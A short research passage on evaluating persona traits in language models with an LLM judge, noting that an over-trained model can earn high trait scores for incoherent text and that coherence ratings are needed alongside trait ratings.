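*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) uses the protocol from the persona-vectors work, with ten answers to each of 20 questions, and compares its main judge with Llama-3.3-70B. The judge rates coherence as well as the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) trained models to be playful or poetic and found that a model pushed too far could still get a high trait rating after its text had stopped making sense, because the typical words and style remained. An attribution for the trait rating alone would give full credit to the data behind such a model.
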